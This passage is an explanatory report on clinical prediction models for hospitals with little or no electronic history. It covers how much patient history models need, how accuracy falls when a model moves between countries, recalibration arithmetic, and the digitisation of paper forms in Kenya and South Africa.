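The researchers then withheld visits one at a time, for 100 patients per outcome. For all seven outcomes, the latest visit alone predicted better than the earliest, by 0.02 to 0.24 in AUROC. For five of the seven, the last two visits did at least as well as the full laboratory history. A clinic with no archive could therefore recover much of the benefit by doing the right test now, if it can afford to. The rest of the record became more useful when the earlier values were missing. In the 11 comparisons where those values predicted worse than the rest of the record, adding the rest of the record to them raised AUROC by 0.076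 on average.

### Readmission, the hardest case for paper

Predicting who will return to hospital seems to need history more than most tasks do. In *Temporal Data Requirement for Predicting Unplanned Hospital Readmissions*, Mohammadi, Vahdat and colleagues (2026) studied how much history is needed, using data from 7,174 American patients who had hip or knee surgery between 2006 and 2016. They tried windows ranging from the day of surgery alone to one reaching back three years. Their models used coded data such as diagnoses and laboratory results, the text of clinicians' notes, or both. The table compares results using the day of surgery alone with results when three months of history were added.

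| Information | Hip, day of surgery | Hip, plus 3 months | Knee, day of surgery | Knee, plus 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded data | 0.643 | 0.692 | 0.668 | 0.693 |
| Clinical notes | 0.875 | 0.890 | 0.909 | 0.929 |
| Both | 0.881 | 0.888 | 0.881 | 0.930 |

History improved accuracy in every comparison, but the kind of information mattered more. Models using notes from the day of surgery predicted much better than models using coded data with three months of history. Surgeons at hospitals that keep paper files also write notes, but a model can't use them until somebody turns them into digital text.

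Small differences in this table may be due to chance, because each score comes from the best of many models. For knee patients, adding coded data to the notes from the day of surgery lowered AUROC from 0.909 to 0.881. An increase of 0.02 from history is smaller than that unexplained drop. The notes from the day also contain some history. For example, the first line of the published sample note describes an operation to replace an earlier artificial knee.

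Models that used coded data improved with up to 12 months of history and then levelled off, while models that used notes did best with three to six months. For hip patients, a simple word-counting model scored 0.873 with the day's notes, 0.898 with three months of notes and 0.803 with three years. Three years of notes contain many words unrelated to the operation, and a model trained on only a few thousand patients can wrongly treat some of them as warning signs.

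### Can better models make use of longer records?

If old records add little accuracy because simple models use them badly, better models might get more from them. Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024) make the best case for this in *Context Clues*. They trained several kinds of model on the records of 2.5 million patients at an American academic hospital and tested them on 14 tasks, including predicting readmission, abnormal laboratory results and new diagnoses. They varied how many tokens each model could read, where a token is roughly one coded event, such as a diagnosis or a test result.

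The best model could read about 16,000 tokens and had an average AUROC of 0.807. The best earlier model could read 512 tokens and scored 0.777. The two also differed in design, so input length may not explain all of the 0.03 difference. But two of the four designs improved when given more tokens, which suggests that length did help. A third design got much worse beyond about 4,000 tokens, and the fourth gave mixed results.

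The number of tokens in a record is a poor guide to how many years it covers. As Raviez and colleagues point out, a patient who has seen doctors often can fill a long window with a few years of events, whereas a healthy person's whole life may take a few hundred tokens. Even the short window in this comparison could hold 512 events, far more than most patient-held booklets contain. The gain from extending the window from 512 to 16,000 matters to a hospital with a large archive, but it is much less informative for a clinic choosing between using no history and asking the patient five questions.

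Language models can read a record as text without special training on other patients' records, but long records are difficult for them. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in pregnancy care, drawn from 976 real pregnancies at one hospital. Each model answered every question three times: once with only the relevant facts, once with all the records from the day of the decision, and once with the full record up to that point.

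The strongest model answered 79.1% of questions correctly with the relevant facts, 68.7% with the full record and 67.1% with the day's records. Fourteen of the 17 models did better with the full record than with the day's records, by up to 6.7 percentage points, so the past records did contain something useful. But all 17 did best when someone had already picked out the relevant facts, scoring 7.6 to 22.7 points higher than with the full record.

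Accuracy also fell as records got longer. This comparison is weaker, because women with longer records may have had more complicated pregnancies, and their questions could be harder anyway. Most of the 17 models were also small or fast ones, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the strongest models of late 2026 may lose less accuracy. Still, a midwife who types in that a woman's last birth was a caesarean may help a language model more than a hospital that gives it 80 pages of results.

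### Why the results differ

How much a patient's history adds depends partly on how fast the disease develops. A child with pneumonia may die within days, and her oxygen level already reflects how ill she is. Bowel cancer can leave faint traces for years before symptoms appear. But this pattern does not always hold. In Hardin and Reps's study, a longer window of history helped more with predicting sudden bleeding than with predicting chronic kidney disease. The study also predicted all four of its outcomes up to a year ahead, which is a different problem from predicting who will die this week.

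A patient's history often substitutes for a current measurement, so it adds less accuracy when the clinic has that measurement. This could put paper-based clinics at a disadvantage, because they often have fewer tests as well as fewer records, and a patient's past might help more when a nurse cannot order a blood test. The studies don't settle this, because they all used data from digitised health systems. Those that name a country used data from the United States, Britain, Austria or China. None measured what history adds in a hospital that keeps its notes on paper, and none predicted deaths among children with fever.

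Studies that required complete follow-up may also make history look more useful than it would be in practice. Raviez and colleagues required 30 years of continuous registration, and Fu and colleagues four yearly check-ups. Such studies leave out people who move, change clinics or miss appointments. These people would still need care, but a model would have less of their history to use.

### Records that begin late

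Another cause of variation is left-censoring, which means that a patient's record begins after some of the relevant events have happened. Suppose two women each had a stroke in 2018. One has a record that goes back to 2010, so it includes the stroke. The other joined the hospital in 2024, and her record doesn't include it. Most models would treat her the same as someone who had never had a stroke. Hardin and Reps also treated a condition as absent if there was no record of it, as researchers using this kind of database usually have to.

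Differences in record length can make a longer window of patient history less useful. A model trained on "everything on record" may get two years of history for one patient and twenty for another. It may also be used at a hospital where records are shorter than the ones it was trained on. When Hardin and Reps tested their kidney disease models on other databases, the versions that used all available history sometimes did worse than those with a shorter window.

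A hospital that has just gone digital has no electronic history for any of its patients. Suppose that 20% of them have had a stroke, and that their risk of another serious event is 10%, compared with 5% for everyone else. The true average risk is then 6%, but a model using the empty records would give every patient 5%. That is half the true risk for the stroke patients, who most need attention, and nothing on the screen would show that their history was missing.

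The problem shrinks as records build up. If a year of history is enough, as Hardin and Reps found for their outcomes, a new system could supply most of the useful input for making predictions a year after installation. Collecting the data to train a model for long-term predictions would take much longer, but a hospital that borrowed a model from elsewhere wouldn't have to wait for that. It could also shorten the one-year wait by asking each patient about past strokes and typing in the answer.

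### Asking for history and reading it

A clinic without electronic records can still ask for a patient's history, as the nurse can ask the two-year-old's mother. The short list from Hong and colleagues kept most of the benefit of the full record, which suggests how much a clinic might gain by asking.

| Item on the short list | How a paper clinic might get it | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency level | A nurse assigns it on arrival | Staff must use the same scale |
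| Age, sex, language, employment | Ask | Some categories, such as American insurance types, don't carry over |
| Emergency visits and admissions in the past year | Ask, or look in the patient's booklet | Patients may forget or misdate them |
| Number of past operations | Ask | A patient may not count minor procedures |
| Medicines, by type | Look at the packets | Patients may not bring them or know their names |

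Even a truthful answer can differ from the record. A hospital's electronic record mostly covers visits to that hospital, whereas a patient asked about the past year will count visits anywhere. If a model was trained on records in which two admissions meant high risk, two admissions that a patient reports to a small rural clinic may not indicate the same risk. Developers could avoid this by training the model on patients' answers from the start, but that requires new data. The number of patients needed depends on the model.

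Asking patients also fails when a condition was never diagnosed. A man who has never had his blood pressure measured will say that he doesn't have hypertension. An EHR wouldn't contain the diagnosis either, but measuring his blood pressure with a cuff would show whether he has the condition.

Some history is very hard to get by asking patients. Few people can give their blood fat levels from two years ago, which were among the most useful items in Fu and colleagues' hypertension model. Nobody could recite the hundreds of minor events that Raviez and colleagues' model used. Tools that depend on slow trends in laboratory results need some kind of record. This could be a booklet page with one line per visit, if staff fill it in more fully than they did the Malawian booklets.

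Researchers have begun to study questioning patients as a task in itself. *ELICITED* (2026) describes a test in which a model questions a simulated patient, instead of receiving a finished record, and then judges how urgently that patient needs care. This is closer to what happens at a clinic's front desk. But a simulated patient can't show how well real people remember, or what a frightened mother will say about her child when the queue is long.

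A hospital with an EHR could test how well patients' answers substitute for their records. Its staff could ask several hundred arriving patients the questions on Hong and colleagues' list, run the model once on the answers and once on the records, and compare both sets of predictions with the patients' actual outcomes. If the predictions from the answers were nearly as accurate, a clinic without an archive could use the same questions with more confidence.

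## Whether a model trained on another hospital's records still works

A hospital without an archive can use a model trained on another hospital's records. The district hospital with the feverish two-year-old could do this right away, because its nurse can measure everything a simple risk score needs. But the model was trained on data from other children, who were examined and treated by different staff, so its predictions may be wrong for this girl.

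Fuller, Hasan and colleagues (2023) found in *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model* that accuracy can fall a long way. They trained a model to predict who would die or need intensive care within 30 days, using data from 282,051 people who came to emergency departments in South Africa's Western Cape with suspected COVID-19. They then tested the model, unchanged, on three other groups.

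| Patients | Had the outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Western Cape, earlier waves | 4.0% | 0.91 |
| Western Cape, Omicron wave | 2.0% | 0.84 |
| United Kingdom, first wave | 22.1% | 0.72 |
| Sudan, two early waves | 35.7% | 0.62 |

The model became less accurate in its own province once a new variant arrived. It also did worse in Sudan than in Britain, which counts somewhat against the view that African hospitals mainly need models trained on African data. Missing information may explain some of the drop in Sudan. The Sudanese data did not include patients' level of consciousness, one of the model's most useful inputs, and only half the patients had complete records for the other inputs.

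### What changes between hospitals

A model's predictions reflect how common the outcome was among the patients it was trained on. The South African model predicted too much risk during the Omicron wave, when bad outcomes were half as common as before, and too little in Britain, where they were five times as common. Smart Triage, a risk score for sick children, had a similar problem. Its developers built it at a Ugandan clinic that admitted about 20% of the children it saw, according to *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group*. Kigo, Kamau and colleagues (2024) tested it at two Kenyan hospitals that admitted only 8.9% and 4.5%, as reported in *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*.

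Hospitals also see different kinds of patients. A walk-in clinic sees many children with colds and a few with severe pneumonia, and the two groups are easy to tell apart. At a referral hospital almost every child is seriously ill, so the same model would have a lower AUROC even if its risk estimate for each child were correct. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) therefore compares accuracy separately for patients who resemble those the model was trained on. If the model does well on these patients, the overall fall is mostly due to the new hospital's different mix of patients. Poor accuracy even in this group, which the study found to some extent at one hospital, suggests that the model itself may be less reliable than its developers thought.

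The same measurement can also mean different things in different places. *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries* (Yang, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) compared data from four British hospital groups with data from the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City. Breathing rate and temperature differed most. The researchers suggest that busy staff in Vietnam may have counted breaths carefully only when a patient looked unwell, and that the hospital's non-digital thermometers gave less detailed readings.

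They then trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 on data from all five sites. Leaving out temperature raised the AUROC in Vietnam from 0.723 to 0.768, but leaving out breathing rate lowered it to 0.694. Breathing rate was still useful even when roughly counted, so developers cannot drop every input that differs between hospitals. A training method that rewarded the model for treating the sites alike reached a higher AUROC, 0.781.

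A model built from decision trees, without any such correction, had the highest AUROC in Vietnam, 0.836. But at the cut-off chosen for all the sites together, it wrongly flagged 84% of the Vietnamese patients who did not have COVID-19. Only 2.6% of the training data came from Vietnam, so the British patients largely determined the cut-off.

### When a model learns how staff behave

An EHR also records what staff decided to do, and a model can learn from those decisions instead of from the illness. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes*, studied this in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later.

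The timing of a test predicted survival better than its result for 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved on predictions from age, sex and race. For example, an abnormal white blood cell count can be a sign of infection or cancer, but 91.4% of patients with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. survived, compared with 85.4% of those with a normal count at 4 a.m. This is because doctors in those hospitals rarely ordered a test at 4 a.m. unless they were worried about the patient.

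Agniel and colleagues argue that developers should model this information openly instead of treating it as noise. It is useful in Boston but could be dangerous elsewhere. If a hospital takes everyone's blood before dawn so that the results are ready for the morning round, a model from Boston might rate all its patients as high-risk. At a hospital whose laboratory closes at night, the sickest patients would have no 4 a.m. test to show that their doctors were worried, so the model might underestimate their risk.

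The Boston data are 20 years old, and the researchers used simple models of one kind of test at a time, so the 68% figure may not apply to a modern model with hundreds of inputs. But the underlying problem remains. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) warns that staff test sicker patients more often and order many tests because they already suspect something is wrong.

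Treatment data can make a model's predictions wrong in the same way. The most important input to the South African COVID-19 model was whether the patient needed extra oxygen, which the records showed by whether staff gave it. In a clinic that has no oxygen, a model could misclassify a very ill patient as not needing it, because no patient there receives any. A borrowed model is safer if it uses only signs that staff measure in every patient, such as temperature and blood oxygen.

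### A British model in Vietnam

Yang, Dung and colleagues tested several ways of moving a model from a rich country to a poorer one (*Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, 2024). The model used information from a patient's arrival at hospital to detect COVID-19. They trained it on patients from Oxford's hospitals, 701 with confirmed COVID-19 and a much larger group from before the pandemic. They tested it on 72,223 patients from four British hospital groups and 3,431 from intensive care units at two infectious disease hospitals, the one in Ho Chi Minh City and another in Hanoi.

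The British and Vietnamese data shared 14 inputs: five vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and two blood pressure readings) and nine blood test results. In Britain, the models using these inputs had AUROCs of 0.757 to 0.817. In Vietnam, the unchanged neural network had an AUROC of 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The researchers then tried two remedies. They trained a new neural network on local patients only, and they tried transfer learning, which starts with the network already trained in Oxford and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) by training it further on local patients. Both remedies used the earliest 20% of each hospital's patients for training, about 360 people in Ho Chi Minh City and 320 in Hanoi, and another 20% to choose the cut-off.

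| Neural network | AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUROC in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Trained only in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
| Trained only in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| British, retrained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| British, retrained in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |

Training on a few hundred local patients therefore worked better than training on the whole Oxford dataset alone. Networks trained on the Oxford data and then retrained locally did better than purely local networks in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the Hanoi network tested in Hanoi, where the small difference could easily be due to chance.

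The Vietnamese data lacked some blood tests that the original British tool used, so the researchers filled the gaps with values blended from similar British patients. Retrained networks that used these values had the best results in the study, with AUROCs of 0.663 to 0.727, but their advantage over retrained networks without them could also have been due to chance. The substituted values slightly raised the unchanged British network's AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City, to 0.590.

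Even 0.727 is well below the British scores, probably in part because the task was harder. Between 4% and 12% of the British patients had COVID-19, and the rest included people with unrelated problems such as a broken leg. In one Vietnamese unit 75% of patients had COVID-19, and in the other 65% did. Many of the remaining patients had infections such as bacterial pneumonia, which affect vital signs and blood tests in ways similar to COVID-19. The data may also have contained errors. One patient's haemoglobin was recorded as 11 grams per litre, which is almost impossibly low and might have been 11 grams per decilitre, a common value.

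The study tested an extreme case by moving a model from general emergency departments to specialist intensive care during a pandemic. It shows that a model trained elsewhere can fail almost completely, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. The source of the Vietnamese data is encouraging for hospitals without an EHR archive, because it was a shared intensive care database that hospitals fill in to improve their care.

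### Some outcomes transfer better than others

A model trained in one rich country can also fail in another. In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on intensive care patients in Boston and used it, unchanged, to predict deaths elsewhere. Its AUROC was 0.868 in Bern, 0.834 across a group of American hospitals and 0.489 in Amsterdam. The researchers checked that units of measurement had not caused the failure in Amsterdam, and attributed it to differences in patients and in how staff measured them.

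After retraining on local data, the model predicted deaths with an AUROC of at least 0.955 in every database. These predictions were easier than they might seem, because the model used data from the last 48 hours of each stay, when many dying patients are already visibly worse. A more informative comparison is with a second task, predicting whether a patient would leave intensive care within 48 hours. On that task, starting from the Boston model was no better than training a new one on local patients. The timing of a discharge depends on free beds and local rules as well as on signs such as low blood pressure, which is dangerous everywhere.

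*Assessing optimal methods for transferring machine learning models* (Millarch, Bonde and colleagues, 2023) compared similar approaches for injured patients in Denmark. It used data on 979,008 American patients but only 1,534 Danish ones, of whom 121 died. The table gives each approach's best AUROC.

| Training data | Death in hospital | Stay longer than two days |
|---|---|---|
| Danish only | 0.974 | 0.890 |
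| American only | 0.985 | 0.888 |
| American or mixed, then Danish | 0.988 | 0.879 |

Training on American patients' records seemed to help predict deaths, which are rare in a small dataset, but not long stays. The differences are too small to be sure of, because the Danish test group included only 22 deaths. The study does show that an American model can work well in Denmark without changes. But both countries record the same detailed injury scores, which a district hospital in Uganda may not.

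### Newer models

Researchers have also been testing whether foundation models transfer more easily. These large models are trained once on broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that foundation models trained on EHRs still routinely lose accuracy at new institutions.

In *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026) tested a foundation model from Stanford at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. The model turned each patient's record into 768 numbers, which a smaller local model used to predict length of stay. These predictions accounted for 70.5% of the variation in length of stay (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 68.5% for predictions from counts of the codes in each record and about 50% for a basic model using age, sex, department and recent admissions.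 For cancer and rehabilitation patients, the code counts did slightly better than the foundation model.

This gain is modest for a hospital with an archive and of little use to a hospital without one. The smaller model learned from roughly 65,000 Italian admissions, so the American model did not remove the need for local data. The hospital also had to translate its codes into Stanford's, which it managed for 98% of diagnosis codes but only 36% of medicine codes. Nicora and colleagues say that earlier tests of the same model took place in North America, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform in hospitals in Africa or South Asia.

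Another kind of foundation model works with ordinary tables, such as a spreadsheet with one row per patient. TabPFN, the best known, was trained on many other tables. A user gives it data on some local patients with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcome for a new patient without further training. This approach suits a clinic with little data much better.

*Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN on household survey data for 68,856 young children in 16 countries, ten of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The models predicted anaemia from facts such as a child's age, growth and recent illnesses, the family's wealth and the altitude of their home. TabPFN ranked children by their risk of anaemia better than three standard methods did when there were fewer than about 200 local children to learn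 from. With all the local data, the methods performed about equally well.

When the researchers also trained models on 15 countries and tested them on the one left out, AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.59 to 0.76 for models trained within each country. AUROC depended more on the country than on the method, and anaemia was hard to predict among children in Sierra Leone and Liberia even with local data. TabPFN can therefore make better use of a small dataset, but it cannot supply information that the inputs lack. To find out whether a particular child has anaemia, a clinic would do better to measure the child's haemoglobin.

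Tests in South Asia have also begun. *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis* (2026) describes fitting TabPFN to data from Chinese patients with fatty liver disease, then testing it on Indian and Malaysian patients. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* tests language models on Pakistani clinical notes. Neither paper tests whether a model trained on American patient histories can predict what will happen to South Asian patients.

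### Choosing a remedy by the local data it needs

A hospital can use a borrowed model as it is, recalibrate it, retrain it or build a new one. Using it as it is requires no local training data, but the hospital still needs to test it locally. Clinics normally use image readers and language-model assistants this way too. An unchanged model can work well enough if staff only need to know whom to see first. The unchanged Ugandan triage score, which uses nine inputs such as heart rate, arm circumference and whether the parent was worried, had AUROCs of 0.826 and 0.784 in the two Kenyan hospitals.

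Recalibration is for a model that ranks patients well but predicts risks that are too high or too low. The simplest version needs only the outcome rate in each place. It works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that 2% of patients died where the model was built and 8% die locally. The multiplier for the odds is

(0.08 / 0.92) ÷ (0.02 / 0.98) = 4.26.

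A predicted risk of 10% has odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 4.26 gives odds of 0.473, and converting back to a risk gives 0.473 / 1.473, or 32%.

Counting patients shows why this works. Of 10,000 patients at the original hospital, 200 die and 9,800 survive. Suppose that 20 of those who die and 180 of those who survive arrive with a particular set of signs. The risk for someone with those signs is 20 in 200, or 10%. At the local hospital, 800 in 10,000 die, four times as many, so about 80 of them should have these signs. The other 9,200 survive, and about 169 of them should have the signs. The risk for someone with these signs at the local hospital is therefore 80 in 249, or 32%.

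This calculation assumes that patients who die have similar characteristics at both hospitals, and that patients who survive do too. That assumption would fail if the local death rate were higher because the local hospital had no oxygen. Some children who died there would have fairly mild pneumonia that they would have survived at the original hospital.

The Kenyan results suggest that the assumption can be quite wrong. Kigo and colleagues recalibrated the triage score using predictions and outcomes for local children. At the first hospital, their correction lowers a predicted risk of 40% to 13%. Correcting only for the difference in admission rates, about 20% in Uganda and 8.9% in Kenya, would have lowered it to 21%. The comparison is rough because the Ugandan figure is for the whole clinic, but it suggests that the children, the measurements or the doctors' reasons for admitting them also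 differed.

Recalibration did not change how the score ranked children, but it meant the hospital needed new cut-offs. Keeping the old emergency cut-off of 40% would have left many of the sickest children out of the emergency group.

Staff can get the local rate from a paper register if it records how each stay ended. They would need to count the same kind of patient and the same outcome as the model's developers did, and include enough patients for a precise estimate. If 8 of 100 patients died, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, and the corrected risk in the example could be from 19% to 49%. With 80 deaths among 1,000 patients, the range for the corrected risk narrows to 27–37%.

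Recalibration of this kind would not have made the British model useful in Hanoi, because the model ranked patients hardly better than chance. Improving the ranking requires retraining, for which a register of admissions and deaths is no longer enough. The hospital needs each patient's signs together with the outcome. The Vietnamese study used several hundred patients for this, and the Danish one about 1,000. Developers can retrain the whole network or keep part of it fixed, as Pardo and colleagues did in some of their tests.

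Building a new model usually takes the most local data, because the model learns from that data alone. It makes most sense to build one when the outcome depends on local practice, such as the date of discharge, or when the borrowed model uses tests the hospital doesn't have. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* notes that nobody has yet studied systematically how similar two hospitals' patients must be before adapting a large model works better than training a new one. A hospital with enough data to retrain a borrowed model can also train a small model of its own and compare the two on later patients.

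## Whether paper records can be turned into usable data

A hospital that keeps paper files has usually recorded by hand the signs and outcomes it would need to retrain a borrowed model. Staff can type them into a computer, which takes a Kenyan records officer about seven minutes per page. In a paper-to-digital pipeline, staff scan or photograph a page, software extracts its contents and a person checks the result. How well this works depends mainly on the form. It also depends on whether the hospital wants data on future patients, for whom it can print new forms, or on patients whose forms are already filled in.

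### From a form to a row of data

Suppose the admission form for the feverish two-year-old has a "yes" box and a "no" box for whether she can drink. A program can tell the boxes apart by their position, but if the page is crooked in the scanner, the program may read the wrong part of the page. Designers therefore print alignment marks, small shapes at fixed points on the page. The program uses these marks to measure and correct the image's tilt and stretch before it looks for the boxes.

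Tuti and colleagues made machine-readable versions of three forms in the Kenyan newborn file: the admission record, the discharge summary and the form that a nurse or midwife fills in when a baby moves from the maternity ward. They worked on the designs with nurses, doctors and records officers for most of 2024.

Some existing paper forms can be digitized without adding alignment marks. *Computer vision digitization of smartphone images of anesthesia paper health records* (Folks, Naik and colleagues, 2024) used 500 phone photographs of anaesthesia charts from a teaching hospital in Kigali, Rwanda. The program aligned each image using four printed headings near the corners, such as "Patient Position". This failed when handwriting or another sheet covered a heading, or when the photo cut it off. The program read checkboxes with over 99% accuracy, and blood pressures, which staff draw as arrows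 on a grid, with an average error of just over 1 mmHg. It was less accurate on handwritten numbers such as oxygen saturation, at 85.2%.

Some of the same researchers then designed a chart that needs less handwriting (Naik, Folks and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging the Anesthesia Digital Data Gap in Low-Middle-Income Countries*). They replaced free text with checkboxes, preprinted the names of common medicines and added number codes for medicines that staff write by hand. The average error for oxygen saturation was only 0.19 percentage points. But the test used nine charts that anaesthesia staff had filled in with made-up data, probably more neatly than they would during an operation.

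*Digital ≠ paperless* describes a cheaper method, in which a health worker uses a rubber stamp to print checkboxes on ordinary paper and photographs it. The stamp can't capture a heart rate or a written description. A triage score that uses breathing rate would need a form with space for numbers, or boxes for ranges such as "40 to 49 breaths a minute".

Once the image is straight, the program cuts out each field and reads it separately. The Kenyan researchers took a neural network trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further on images of the forms, paired with values that records officers had typed and checked. About 400 records were enough for it to read checkboxes well, but handwriting took considerably more. At seven minutes a page, typing 400 pages takes about 47 hours, so even an automated system requires much manual work at the start.

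A records officer then checks the extracted values against the image of the page and corrects any errors. The corrected values go into a database, and the image stays on file. To be useful for training a model, the database must also link each baby's admission record to their discharge summary, so both pages need the same patient number.

### Results from eight Kenyan hospitals

The eight hospitals with the largest newborn units in a network of 21 used the new forms in those units from November 2024 to May 2025. They admitted 7,118 babies during the study, and 91.1% of the babies' files contained the new admission record. The forms were filled in by 1,615 clinicians, so the program processed a wide range of handwriting.

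Of the checkboxes the program marked as ticked, 98.9% really were ticked, and it found 99.0% of all ticked boxes. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 98.9%. It read 95.7% of handwritten fields, such as age, weight and blood sugar, without any errors. These figures are averages across eight hospitals, with the program tested on each hospital after being trained only on the other seven.

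The comparison with manual typing is more striking, because people made so many mistakes.

| | Manual typing | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that needed correction | 84% | 33% |
| Median number of wrong fields on those pages | 2 | 2 |
| Time per page | 7 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

The 84% covers all 12,070 usable pages, while the 33% comes from a sample. The pipeline was timed in a test on 600 records, but manual entry was timed separately, in workshops where 16 records officers typed data into DHIS2. Tuti and colleagues report a 50% saving in staff time in one place and about 36% in another. The lower figure is safer because it matches the fall from 7 minutes to 4.5. In a unit with 1,000 admissions a year and three pages per baby, a 36% saving would free about 125 hours, or three working weeks. That is useful, but the hospital would still need about 225 hours of staff time a year.

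The scanners cost about $150 each and the software uses free, open-source tools, so the main running cost is records officers' time. This system would cost a hospital much less than an EHR with a tablet for every nurse, and ward staff can keep writing on paper during a power cut.

### The unreadable discharge summaries

The pipeline's biggest failure came from the quality of the pages rather than the program's ability to read. Staff scanned 17,074 pages, and the researchers rejected 5,004 of them (29%) for poor quality. Of the rejected pages, 4,200 were discharge summaries, which had been scanned from carbon copies with writing that even people could barely see. Clinicians had used 5,245 discharge summaries, so about four in five were unusable, compared with about 7% of the other two forms.

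The discharge summary is the most important page to preserve because it contains the diagnoses and the outcome, which developers need as labels for a risk model. Only about 1,000 readable summaries remained from 7,118 admissions, or about one for every seven babies. A developer could therefore have the breathing rate and temperature on arrival for thousands of newborns without knowing whether they survived.

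The readable discharge summaries may also underrepresent deaths. When a baby dies, the file may contain a death notification, which was not one of the three redesigned forms. A model trained only on discharge summaries could therefore underestimate babies' risk of dying.

This problem looks fixable. Hospitals usually make a carbon copy because the top sheet goes somewhere else, probably home with the family, so staff could scan the top sheet before it leaves. They could also type in the outcome and its date, and leave the other fields to the program. In the Kenyan study, records officers typed in all three forms to create training data, so the researchers did not need scans to learn what had happened to the babies.

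Finding out why a patient died is harder. *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites the team's earlier work, in which software correctly extracted the immediate cause of death from 75.7% of scanned handwritten death certificates. Many people who die at home have no certificate. Researchers can then use verbal autopsy, in which an interviewer asks relatives about the person's last illness and a doctor or program infers the cause. *LAVA* (2025) reports that language models' first choice of cause was correct in 48–54% of such cases. The models did better with distinctive causes, such as homicide and deaths in childbirth, than with different kinds of heart disease. Because cause-of-death labels are this unreliable, a developer would do better to predict death from any cause than death from a specific cause such as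 pneumonia.

### Old forms and general-purpose models

The Kenyan program reads only the forms it was trained on, which the hospitals began using in November 2024, so it can't read the files from 2015. To read those, a hospital would need a multimodal language model, which accepts an image with written instructions and returns the image's contents as text.

*From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of these models on the South African maternity case record, which a woman carries through her pregnancy. A national medicine safety registry follows about 15,000 women at 17 clinics and pays people to type in these records. All 17 models were tested on four made-up forms, and nine were also tested on 49 real ones.

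The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, got about 85% of fields exactly right on a typical real form, counting blank fields they correctly left blank. Of the fields that staff had filled in, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 78% right and GPT-5.4 got 76%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest hallucination rate, inventing entries for 6% of the fields that staff had left blank.

Accuracy varied widely between sections of the form. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% right in the medical history section, which consists mostly of choices from a short list. No model did better than 56% in the test results section. Staff write extra results in the margins of that section because it has room for three repeat HIV tests, while current guidelines can require up to eight. They also use codes that the form doesn't explain, such as 1 for a smoker, 2 for a former smoker and 3 for a non-smoker. Clinic clerks know these codes, but the researchers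 had to explain them to the models in the instructions.

Listing the permitted answers for each multiple-choice field also helped. Accuracy across the whole form hardly changed, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 score, calculated so that rare answers counted as much as common ones, rose from 0.39 to 0.66. This could matter for risk models, which often predict something rare. The outcomes of the woman's earlier pregnancies were among the easiest fields to read, with an average accuracy of 95%, so models can read an outcome well if the form offers a short list of choices.

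When a model could not read a field, it left the field blank or filled it with a plausible guess or an invented entry. It did not flag these fields, so a person checking the result would not know where to look. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only 49 forms, and newer models may do better.

Hospitals with EHRs have the same difficulty, because many store scanned paper as pictures. At Hsu and colleagues' health system in Houston, 1,204 patients aged 50 or over had a scanned copy of a short memory test in 2025. Only 0.5% of them, about six people, had the result in a form a computer could search.

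### Misread doses and invented drugs

A single accuracy figure gives every mistake the same weight. If a model reads 50 mg as 500 mg, the record still shows the right medicine, and a pharmacist may notice the odd dose. If it adds a diabetes drug that nobody prescribed, the record suggests that the patient has diabetes. A risk model that uses medicines as inputs would then treat a person without diabetes as having it.

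*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored reading errors and invented content separately. It tested four models on 200 handwritten prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India, three times each. The table shows how well each model read the list of medicines, how often it skipped hard-to-read entries that a person could make out, and how often it filled in something that was not on the page.

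| Model | Score on the medicine list | Hard entries skipped | Absent entries filled in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.8% | 22% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1% | 19% | 17% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49.5% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.1% | 20% | 21% |

The two models that skipped the fewest hard entries also produced the most fabricated content. A hospital might reasonably prefer a model that skips more entries, since a person can fill a gap more easily than spot a plausible fabrication.

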